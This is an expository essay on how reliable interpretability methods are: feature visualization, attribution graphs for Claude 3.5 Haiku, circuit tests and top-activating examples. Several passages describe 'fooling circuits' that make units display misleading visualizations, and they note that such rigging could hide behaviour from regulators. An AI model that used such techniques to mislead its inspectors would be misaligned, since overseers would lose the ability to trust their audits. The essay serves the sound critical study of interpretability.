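They count a visualization method as unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualization without changing how the unit behaves on relevant test data. To show that feature visualization is unreliable in this sense, they added a "fooling circuit" to InceptionV1. Suppose that unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to doughnuts. The researchers trained a small classifier, $E$, that outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for an image from any stage of feature visualization. Three more units combine these outputs,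 with $k$ a large constant:

$$B = \max(0,\, D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\, F + kE - k), \qquad A = B + C.$$

On a natural image, $E = 1$, so $B$ is zero and $A$ equals $F$. During feature visualization, $E = 0$, so $C$ is zero and $A$ equals $D$. Unit $A$ therefore responds to feathers in natural images, but its feature visualization shows a doughnut.

Geirhos and colleagues repeated the circuit for every unit in the last layer, so that each displayed the visualization belonging to a different class. With a small modification, they made units display the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The loss came from the classifier, which distinguished natural from synthetic images 99.49% of the time. The classifier did equally well after the researchers switched off all the random transformations, even though this made the visualizations look substantially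 different.

Their second method needs no classifier. Optimized images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added units that stay inactive until the activation exceeds the natural range and then steer the optimization. In ResNet-50, another image classifier, they made the optimized images for all 512 units of one layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

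A defender of the method can reply that these networks were rigged, and that people still have good reason to trust the method on ordinary networks. Geirhos and colleagues largely agree. They call the fooling methods a proof of concept and accept that most developers don't want to deceive anyone. They also note that in the first fooling method, units $D$ and $F$ keep their original visualizations, so only someone who looked at $A$ alone would be deceived.

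The reply is weaker when a regulator inspects a model that a company supplied, because the company might want to hide something and the regulator would need a method that works on rigged networks. For the ordinary researcher, the reply holds only if visualizations are reliable in ordinary networks. People trust thermometers because they have checked them against other instruments, and feature visualization needs the same kind of checking.

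### An ordinary network

Geirhos and colleagues ran such a check on an unmodified InceptionV1. They used the last layer, where each unit stands for one ImageNet class, so it is clear what each should detect. They reasoned that if a visualization of the "cat" unit captures how the network recognizes cats, it should activate much the same earlier units as photographs of cats do.

They measured similarity by rank correlation, which is high when two images put a layer's units in nearly the same order of activation. For each layer they compared photographs of the same class with one another ($\rho_{\text{same}}$), photographs of different classes ($\rho_{\text{diff}}$), and visualizations with photographs of the matching class ($\rho_{\text{vis}}$). They then put the result on a common scale:

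$$S = \frac{\rho_{\text{vis}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}.$$

A visualization scores 1 if it resembles photographs of its class as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 if it resembles them no more than an unrelated photograph does. The full comparison would have taken about 1,800 years of computing time, so the researchers used ten randomly chosen classes with ten visualizations each.

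$S$ was close to zero through roughly the first two thirds of the network, where the activations for a cat visualization were about as similar to those for photographs of pizza as to those for photographs of cats. It rose only in the last third.

A reviewer asked whether the visualizations failed only because they are unlike the training images, so the researchers looked at two more sets of photographs, one containing only objects from outside the ImageNet classes. Even there, two photographs of the same kind of object produced more similar activations than a visualization and its matching photographs did, except in the last few layers, so an ordinary shift to unfamiliar photographs can't explain the result.

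This weakens the reply about rigged networks, because nobody had tampered with this network and its visualizations still activated most of its layers very differently from the way photographs did. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization does not explain how the network processes natural images.

That conclusion is stronger than the test can support. The correlation covers all of a layer's units, which in the largest layer means 802,816 values, and most of these have little to do with cats. A visualization could activate the few units that matter for recognizing cats and still get a low score because it lacks the walls, carpets and lighting of real photographs. The researchers accept that low-level detail may differ, but argue that similarity should still appear in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects. But the correlation gives those units no special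 weight. Testing whether the relevant units were active would require identifying them first and comparing only those.

The check also covers ten classes in the final layer of one network. Interpretability articles more often visualize hidden units, for which researchers don't know the right answer beforehand and visualizations may be better or worse. An image can also pass the check and still mislead people. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass but whose visualization realistically shows cows on grass.

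The low scores show that these visualizations are very unlike photographs inside the network, but not whether people can use them to predict what a unit will do. A caricature has proportions that no face has and would score poorly in a pixel-by-pixel comparison with photographs, but it can still help someone pick out the right person in a crowd.

### What the theorem rules out

Geirhos and colleagues also ask when such predictions are *guaranteed* to succeed. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that assigns every possible image an activation between 0 and 1. They assume that optimization works perfectly, so the viewer learns which images activate the unit most and least, and the activation for each. The viewer may then use any rule to predict the activation for new images.

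Without looking at the pictures, a viewer who always guesses the midpoint between a unit's highest and lowest activation is never wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem is that no rule based on the pictures can guarantee a smaller error. For every unit and every rule, there is some unit with exactly the same visualization for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image.

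Images that consist of one number between 0 and 1 are enough to illustrate the proof. Suppose a unit's activation is lowest, 0, at $x = 0.2$ and highest, 1, at $x = 0.8$. One such unit stays at 0 until $x = 0.5$ and then climbs to 1 at $x = 0.8$. Another starts to climb at $x = 0.2$, reaches 1 at $x = 0.5$ and stays there. Both have the same strongest and weakest inputs, but at $x = 0.5$ the first unit's activation is 0 and the second's is 1. Any single prediction for $x = 0.5$ must therefore be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them.

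The two functions are also neural networks, because a large enough network can represent any function made of straight pieces, so knowing that the unit belongs to a network doesn't help the viewer. Knowing that its activation only rises with $x$ doesn't help either. A second theorem shows that the viewer can't even be sure whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Predictions are reliable only under very strong assumptions, such as that the function is constant, or that it is a straight line and its input is a single number. Knowing a limit on how fast the activation can change helps only when the limit is low.

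This worst-case theorem guarantees that a misleading twin exists for every unit, but not that training ever produces it. The theorem covers trained networks only in the sense that some dataset exists for which the function would be the best possible fit. Geirhos and colleagues say their counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily learn, but they leave open how often this happens with realistic data.

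Geirhos and colleagues point out that their results also extend to dataset examples, because two units could agree on their five or ten most activating photographs and differ elsewhere. More generally, any finite set of observations is consistent with functions that behave differently on the next input. The theorem refutes the claim that a visualization alone guarantees an understanding of a unit. But it gives little reason to prefer photographs to visualizations, and it doesn't estimate how often people's guesses are wrong.

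It does suggest that simpler units should be easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues made a preliminary test of this with 84 units for which earlier experiments had measured how well people could make predictions. People had done worse on units whose gradient turned more sharply during the first steps of optimization (rank correlation −0.36). A second measure of simplicity, based on the whole path of the optimization, had no detectable relation to how well people did.

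Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore, not to confirm, and always combining it with other evidence such as dataset examples. A researcher who sees fur in an optimized image, for example, has a hypothesis worth testing. *Feature Visualization* similarly describes the method as one building block among others that will never be fully satisfactory by itself. The two articles differ more on what the images show than on how researchers should use them.

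### Whether people can predict a unit's response

If a visualization helps people understand a unit, they should be able to predict what activates it. Borowski and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2021. Participants saw reference images that activated an InceptionV1 unit strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it more. They were right 82% of the time with optimized reference images and 92% with natural photographs, compared with 50% for guessing.

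The images therefore conveyed information, but plain photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, conveyed more. The task was also easy because, as Geirhos and colleagues note, one photograph in each pair always had an extremely high activation and the other an extremely low one. A score of 82% on such pairs is weak evidence of how well people could rank two photographs with less extreme activations.

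Photographs might do better than optimized images simply because they resemble the test images. A second experiment from 2021, by Zimmermann and colleagues, gave optimized images a better chance to show their supposed advantage, which is that they separate what causes a unit to activate from what merely correlates with its activation. Participants saw two copies of a photograph, each with a square patch over a different part, and judged which patch would change the unit's activation more. They were right 68% of the time with feature visualizations, 66% to 67% with other kinds of image, including dataset examples, and 60% with no reference images.

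The visualizations added about 8 points. Comparing the 68% with a coin toss might suggest 18, but people can guess without them that covering the main object will matter more than covering the background. The advantage over other images was a point or two, well within the margin of error.

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues used the two-photograph task on 80 units from each of nine vision models and concluded that more capable models are not necessarily easier to interpret. But such comparisons depend on what people would score if they learned nothing from the reference images, and a May 2026 study found that this baseline isn't always 50%.

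In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2023 task with two of the nine models, but replaced the strongly activating reference images with photographs from the middle of each unit's activation ranking (25,000th out of 50,000). These photographs should reveal almost nothing about what activates the unit, yet participants still chose correctly in 60.0% of trials for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32.

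Colin and colleagues attribute this result to elimination. Participants could still see the weakly activating reference images, so they could reject the photograph that resembled them without any idea of what the unit detects. People who say that a picture shows what a unit responds to don't usually mean that it shows what the unit ignores, though knowing that is arguably part of understanding the unit.

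The correction also affects which model looks more interpretable. In 2023, people scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines and find that the order reverses, with a gain of 23 points for ResNet-50 and 26.4 for ViT-B/32. However, a higher baseline leaves less room for improvement. As a share of that room, the gains are about 57% for both models (23 of 40 points and 26.4 of 46.4). It is therefore safer to conclude that these scores don't show either model to be more interpretable.

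### Feeling sure and being right

For their main study, Colin and colleagues designed tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating a wrong answer. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision models and tested the resulting features on people they recruited online. For each feature, participants saw an optimized image, nine photographs that activated the feature strongly, and heatmaps showing where the feature was active in each photograph. Some then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. Others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

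On the clicking task, a score of 50 is equivalent to clicking where the feature's activation was average for the photograph, and 100 means that people clicked where it was highest. Agreement scores are higher when different people described a feature more similarly.

| Model | Clicking score | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
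| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The two supervised models learned from labelled photographs, and the other four are newer general-purpose models that learned in other ways. People did much better than the baseline on all six, so they clearly learned something from the combination of optimized images, photographs and heatmaps. But Colin and colleagues chose the features that mattered most to each model's classification of a set of photographs, rather than picking them at random.

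The last column bears most directly on whether pictures make people too confident. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, although they located those features worst and agreed least about what they were. They were slightly less confident about ViT-B's features, although they scored 15 points higher on them. Colin and colleagues conclude that a model can feel more interpretable than it is, and note that other researchers have treated DINOv2's features as a reference for interpretable representations.

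The study shows that people's confidence hardly tracked the large differences in how well they could locate the features. Average confidence ratings differed by only 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and six models are too few to establish a general relationship. The confidence ratings and the clicks also come from separate tasks. A rating of 4 out of 5 isn't a probability, so subtracting the share of correct answers from it wouldn't measure how overconfident people were.

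The study can't show which of the three kinds of picture made participants confident, because every participant saw all of them. Showing some participants only the photographs and heatmaps could reveal whether adding an optimized image improves their predictions or only raises their confidence.

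## Circuit diagrams and what they leave out

An optimized image illustrates one unit. In a circuit diagram, researchers set out which features were active, which influenced which, and how they led to the answer, so the picture can differ from the network in more ways. Anthropic's attribution graphs of March 2025 are a good case to study because the team documented how it draws them, mostly in the companion methods article *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025).

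### Building a substitute for the model

Claude 3.5 Haiku, like other transformer models, has two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers process the information at each position. Most neurons in the MLP layers are polysemantic, so Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons with the features of a *cross-layer transcoder*. The transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the MLP layers' outputs from their inputs. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to all the later ones. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token (a word or part of a word).

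The substitute only partly reproduces the original model. In Haiku, its normalized reconstruction error is 21.7%. In a smaller, 18-layer research model, the best substitute predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, after the researchers had removed the easy ones.

To study a single prompt, they therefore build a *local* replacement model. They measure how far the transcoder's output differs from the original's at each point, and add the difference back as a fixed error term. They also copy the original's attention pattern, which determines how much information each position takes from the others, and hold it fixed. The local model then reproduces the original's output exactly. It would do so however bad the transcoder was, because the error terms would be larger, so the match is no evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

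Fixing the attention pattern makes the influence of one feature on another a simple product. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the direct paths from $s$ to feature $t$, the arrow between them has strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

The drawback is that the graph can't show why the model attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show the interesting part, which is that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph similarly omitted how the model identified 1945 as the correct answer.

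Error terms can hide just as much, because nobody can interpret them and the graph has no arrows leading into them. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led the model to refuse.

### From the raw graph to the finished figure

The prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas is short, but even short prompts can produce graphs with millions of arrows. A program first removes the weak ones. It makes all the arrow strengths positive and scales them so that the arrows into each node add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, $A^2$ contains the strengths of all two-step routes, $A^3$ those of all three-step routes, and so on. The total influence of each node on each other node is

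$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

By default, the program keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the arrows responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 arrows. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read. They show how one graph, for a prompt about an acronym, changes with the threshold. The completeness score measures the share of the important nodes' input that the remaining features account for.

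| Influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

These numbers provide no natural point to stop pruning. In the Dallas graph and their other case-study graphs, Lindsey and colleagues tagged some nodes of interest so that the program would keep them, then pruned once more. They also merged the error terms into one node per token. These steps make the graphs easier to explore, but a tagged node's survival is not independent evidence that it matters.

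Next, the researchers read examples of text that activate each feature, name it, and group related features into boxes. One of the Texas features is active on text about law and government in Texas. The box label "Texas" leaves out that detail, which has little to do with answering "Austin". Groups can be looser than their labels suggest. In a graph about the sport Michael Jordan plays, Ameisen and colleagues included a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the groupings they needed.

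The labels on features can also be wrong. When the researchers studied addition, they could plot a feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found that they had mislabelled many features by relying on text examples alone. For instance, they had thought one feature represented sums ending in 5 in general, but it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The label on the Texas box has not been checked as thoroughly, because nobody can list every input that relates to Texas.

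Finally, Lindsey and colleagues choose which boxes to draw. They leave out features they call "boring", such as those that indicate only that a prompt is about mathematics, although the model needs these to answer. They also noticed a late feature that discourages the model from saying "Austin" when that is the likely next word. They suspect that it regulates the model's confidence, but the account in which the model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin does not include it.

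Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour the final diagrams account for, because the diagrams intentionally omit necessary parts. The completeness scores therefore describe the pruned graphs, and the figures most readers look at have no such score.

### What a success rate tells a reader

Besides their success rate of about a quarter, Lindsey and colleagues disclose that even their successful case studies capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In their study of how Haiku plans rhymes, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. They also write that if an audit with these methods found nothing dangerous in a model, that would be very modest evidence that the model is safe.

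These disclosures should stop a careful reader from concluding that researchers can now explain most of what Haiku does, but they are less useful for judging whether the Dallas diagram is accurate. If the researchers tried 100 prompts and got satisfying insight from 25, they would report the same rate whether 24 of those 25 diagrams were accurate or only 12. The researchers also decide for themselves what counts as satisfying, and a misleading diagram could satisfy them as well as an accurate one. To know how far to trust a particular diagram, a reader has to look at how the researchers tested it.

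The disclosure also helps only people who read it. Someone who sees the Dallas figure on a slide does not see the disclosed rate.

### What the interventions test

The researchers tested the Dallas diagram by changing features inside the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

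The swap is the most persuasive of these results. If the Texas features merely accompanied the answer, replacing them with California features should not have produced the capital of California. Lindsey and colleagues also settled their labels and groups before they measured the effects, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. The experiment is good evidence that Haiku can reach "Austin" on this prompt through something that represents Texas.

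Intervention experiments provide limited evidence for a circuit diagram's individual arrows. With the attention pattern held fixed, suppressing a feature is almost bound to have the predicted effect on the features it directly influences, because the experiment uses the same weights as the graph behind the diagram. Ameisen and colleagues say that only the effects further along the chain provide a real test. They also typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. To change the output, they often had to push features to negative multiples of their original activation instead of switching them off. They describe their choice of strengths as somewhat ad hoc, and suspect they needed such strong pushes because the experiments capture the mechanisms incompletely.

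An experiment on the sum 36 + 59 shows that a single intervention can suggest too neat an explanation. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku confidently answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added the 9 to itself. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. An article with only the first result would have been more convincing but less accurate. The researchers reported both and warned against reading too much into such numbers.

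They also ran broader tests on the 18-layer model. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between the predicted influence and the measured effect was 0.72. In another test, they made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models were similar (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A short chain of arrows is therefore more trustworthy than a long one, unless the researchers have also confirmed the end of the long chain by changing the model's answer, as they did for Dallas.

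### Six published circuits

Researchers drew circuits before attribution graphs existed, usually for a whole task instead of one prompt. Their diagrams connected larger parts of the network, such as whole MLP layers and *attention heads*, the components of an attention layer. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six of these circuits. Two came from networks that programmers had written by hand, so the correct circuit was known. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models:

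- *Induction* continues a repeated sequence, completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley".
- *Docstring* predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.
- *Indirect object* completes "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".
- *Greater-than* completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

Shi and colleagues applied three strict tests. The equivalence test requires the circuit and the full model to each outperform the other on about half the inputs. The independence test requires the model's performance after the circuit is removed to be unrelated to the full model's performance. The minimality test requires that none of the circuit's connections be superfluous, judged against connections the researchers added at random.

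| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-written circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

The two circuits that failed every test came from GPT-2 small, a small but real language model, while the induction and docstring circuits came from toy models. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, without making either circuit match the model less closely. A diagram can therefore include parts that have no visible effect, as well as leave out parts that contribute to the model's behavior.

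A circuit can fail the equivalence test and still be close to the model, because one that did slightly worse on every input would fail however small the difference. The discovered circuits did well on easier tests. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits matched the model's behaviour better than random subnetworks 90% the size of the whole model. The researchers conclude that the circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random. Readers would have been mostly right to treat the published diagrams as rough maps of where a task happens, but wrong to treat them as complete and exact.

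### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even when a circuit passes every test, other circuits in the same network may pass too. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) looked for such circuits in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The researchers tried every possible subnetwork and found 85 that each computed XOR perfectly on their own.

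These circuits also had an average of 535.8 possible interpretations each. For example, a neuron that adds its two inputs has an activation of 0 when both are false, 1 when one is true and 2 when both are. A researcher who counts any activation above 0 as "true" will conclude that the neuron computes OR, while one who counts only 2 as "true" will conclude that it computes AND. Labels for later neurons have to be consistent with those for earlier ones, but Méloux and colleagues still counted 45,543 combinations of circuit and interpretation.

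The researchers also began with two candidate algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so the interventions did not settle which algorithm the network used. An experiment like the California swap can therefore show that a proposed mechanism fits, but not that it is the only one that does.

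The totals exaggerate the problem somewhat, because they count circuits that differ by a single connection separately, and few people would call those rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one in their experiments. They also ask whether an extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation.

It is unclear whether large models have the same problem. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. But when they trained a network on more tasks at once, the number fell, at least up to four tasks. Language models are much larger and learn many more tasks, so the first trend suggests they would have more explanations and the second suggests fewer. In a larger network that distinguishes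 handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. The researchers accept that the problem may not carry over to language models, but think that anyone who believes it doesn't should show why.

A pragmatist can reply that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. That standard is reasonable for someone who wants to change Haiku's answer from Austin to Sacramento. It is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether the model worked out the state first, as most readers would take the diagram to mean. The difference matters most for untested inputs, where explanations that agree on the tested cases may lead to different predictions.

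*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that contradicted each other about the mechanism behind one behaviour. A third study found that both were partly correct but could not be compared directly because their methods differed. Someone who read only one of the two papers would have had little reason to suspect this.

### When a simpler graph skips a step

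Anthropic chose cross-layer transcoders partly because they make graphs simpler. When the model is prompted for Copenhagen's counterpart to "Zagreb: Croatia", the average path through the graph has 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The separate transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into the first layer. If the chain only repeats one piece of information, merging it loses nothing. But Ameisen and colleagues also saw signs that Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer, which the simpler graph doesn't show.

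*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that the training procedure encourages this kind of loss. The researchers built a network that decides whether $a$ differs from $b$ *and* $c$ differs from $d$. Its first layer makes the two comparisons and its second layer combines them. The cross-layer transcoder they trained on this network reproduced every output perfectly, using eight first-layer features and none from the second layer. Four features each recognize one combination of inputs that makes the answer true, and the other four each detect that one of the two comparisons has failed. A graph based on this transcoder would show a lookup table, although the network computes the answer in two steps.

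The penalty that keeps features sparse causes this. Activating another feature adds more to the penalty than letting an active feature write to another layer, because the penalty depends on the length of each feature's output vectors joined into one. Two vectors of length 1 joined in this way have a length of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, so the extra output adds only 0.4. Training therefore favours early features that produce the answer directly.

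The evidence from real language models is less direct. In GPT-2, cross-layer transcoders often had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers in all layers. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, nearly all of the influence in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers. As the article acknowledges, nobody knows the true circuits in these models, so this pattern can't prove that the graphs are wrong.

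One commenter objected that a single layer could compute the toy function, so the shortcut might not matter. The researchers replied that a transcoder should reveal how the original network solved the task. Another commenter cared about the error only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing for that. Anthropic's team has also built a toy example, based on absolute values, to study how a transcoder can diverge from the mechanism it is meant to copy.

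The bias that the researchers describe removes intermediate steps rather than inventing them, so it gives little reason to doubt the step through Texas in the Dallas diagram. It gives more reason to doubt the direct arrows from Dallas to Austin, which Lindsey and colleagues interpret as a shortcut in the model, because those arrows could partly reflect a shortcut in the transcoder.

A later joint report by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations reproduced the main finding in Gemma-2-2B. Its graphs again show Texas features between Dallas and "say Austin", alongside shortcuts. Several of the report's contributors had worked on the original articles, but other groups had written their own software for the method. The two-step route is therefore unlikely to be specific to Haiku or to Anthropic's tools.

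Other replications differed from earlier research. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire applied the method to the greater-than task in GPT-2. According to the joint report, its researchers found many narrow rules of thumb, such as a feature active only for years ending close to 11. They also found a feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help in choosing a later year. The report attributes the features' narrowness to the way sparse transcoders learn. Similarly, other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs of addition show lookup tables.

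The joint report suggests that such differences arise partly because an attribution graph records what happened on a single prompt. It can show how a model computed 57 + 39 without revealing the model's general method for addition, which researchers may recognize only after comparing many prompts.

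## A feature's strongest examples and the rest of its activity

Researchers name the features in an attribution graph by reading passages of text that activate them, and articles usually introduce a feature with its top-activating examples. How much a reader can learn from these examples depends on their *representativeness*, which for a single feature means how closely they resemble all the inputs that activate it. For example, ten photographs of curves are unrepresentative of a unit that also responds to fur, more weakly but much more often.

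A feature's top-activating examples come from the extreme tail of its activity, where activations can be far stronger than the rest. Many units are weakly active quite often but strongly active very rarely. Suppose a unit is active on 100,000 inputs and its activations follow an exponential distribution, which is roughly what researchers found for a well-known curve detector. Each of the ten strongest activations would then be at least nine times the average, but together they would make up only about 0.1% of the unit's total activity.

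This wouldn't matter much if weak activations came from less clear examples of the same thing, as when a unit responds strongly to clear curves and weakly to smudged ones. But the strongest examples alone can't show whether they do.

### Three questions about a feature

When an article says that a feature represents tourist attractions, a reader could take this as an answer to any of three questions:

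- When the feature is strongly active, is the concept present?
- When the feature is weakly active, is the concept present?
- When the concept is present, is the feature active?

A feature's top-activating examples are direct evidence only about its strong activity. Anthropic's interpretability team uses *specificity* for the probability that the concept is present given that the feature is active, and *sensitivity* for the probability that the feature is active given that the concept is present. Elsewhere in machine learning, these are usually called precision and recall.

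A feature can have perfect specificity but low sensitivity. Suppose a feature is active on a tenth of the passages that discuss tourist attractions and on nothing else. Its specificity is 100%, so every example in a gallery will look right, but its sensitivity is only 10%. A reader who assumed that a passage isn't about tourist attractions whenever the feature is inactive would miss nine out of ten of the passages that are.

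### One neuron, three descriptions

Researchers can reach different conclusions about even a feature's strongest activity depending on where they look for examples. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a 2018 language model, using 624,712 sentences from four collections of text: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 items from Wikipedia at large and 198,085 sentences from online novels. BERT's final layer summarizes each sentence as 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as the activation of one neuron.

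The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In the question-answering dataset, the strongest examples were sentences that began with a date and described a historical event. In the novels, they were sentences in which a character takes something out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. Someone who saw only one of these lists could confidently describe the neuron, but the description would not fit the other two.

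To find out how common this was, the researchers had two annotators look for a shared pattern in each set of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that most strongly activated a randomly chosen neuron. Others contained the sentences that most strongly activated a random direction, which is a weighted sum of all the neurons with random weights. The rest contained randomly chosen sentences. Annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether its sentences were strong examples or chosen at random.

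| Sets of ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Strongest for a random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Drawn at random (29 sets) | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The random sentences show that annotators weren't simply inventing the patterns, because sentences at the extreme of a direction do tend to have something in common. However, annotators found patterns just as often for random directions as for neurons, and those patterns were about as strong, covering an average of 6.9 of the ten sentences for random directions and 6.8 for neurons. In this setting, a clear pattern among a neuron's strongest examples is therefore not evidence that the neuron has a special role.

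The samples are small, and Bolukbasi and colleagues report no confidence intervals. Standard 95% intervals would run from about 61% to 91% for neurons and from 66% to 91% for random directions, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the two. The interval for random sentences, from 5% to 31%, is well below both. At least one of the two annotators found a pattern in 15 of the 29 sets of random sentences, so a researcher who works alone and trusts every pattern could easily describe something that isn't there.

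Across the four corpora, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns in each neuron's strongest sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. First, the corpora occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the most extreme sentences in any direction come from a different region for each corpus. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the edge of a region are often alike whatever direction leads there. One question about a lyric in a Dr. Dre song was among the ten strongest examples for 56 neurons. Such outliers can't be the whole explanation, because the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most distant 10% of the Quora questions. Third, some annotators saw patterns much more readily than others.

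The study doesn't show that directions in BERT are meaningless. When the researchers divided each neuron's whole range of activity into five equal groups, they found words that became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. In a single corpus, this happened for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs, compared with about 1.7% expected by chance. Most of these trends depended on the corpus, but for 1.9% of pairs the trend appeared in all four corpora, which is also far more than chance would produce.

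It is less clear how far the result extends to newer work. The researchers looked closely only at the final layer of one model, and only at its summaries of whole sentences. Sparse autoencoders are trained to find directions that are active on few inputs, so their strongest examples might be more informative than those for an arbitrary neuron. Researchers can also guard against the mistake with neuron 221 by testing a description on a second corpus, though that wouldn't tell them much about weaker activity.

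### When a unit is weakly active

In image classifiers, a neuron's weak activations matter more to the network's output than you would expect from a gallery of its top examples. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero in turn and measured how much this changed the network's accuracy and error on each of 50,000 photographs. On average, the 15 photographs that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 0.26% of its total effect. The top 10% accounted for 31%, and the top half for 77%.

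The 15 photographs that activated the neuron most strongly are only 0.03% of the dataset, but each had nearly nine times the effect of an average photograph. The measure may also understate their importance, because it adds up the size of every effect, whether it helped or hurt, so tiny, haphazard effects on thousands of photographs can produce a large total. Even so, a description that covers only the top 15 leaves most of the neuron's influence unexplained.

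A description based on a feature's strongest examples could also be wrong about the rest of its activity. One neuron in the last group of layers responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), an earlier paper from the same researchers about a tool that describes neurons automatically, reports something similar for some of the most interpretable neurons in two networks. The descriptions fitted photographs from the top 0.1% of activations quite well, but many photographs from the top 1% and 5% showed quite different things. Descriptions of simple properties such as colour held up better than descriptions of objects.

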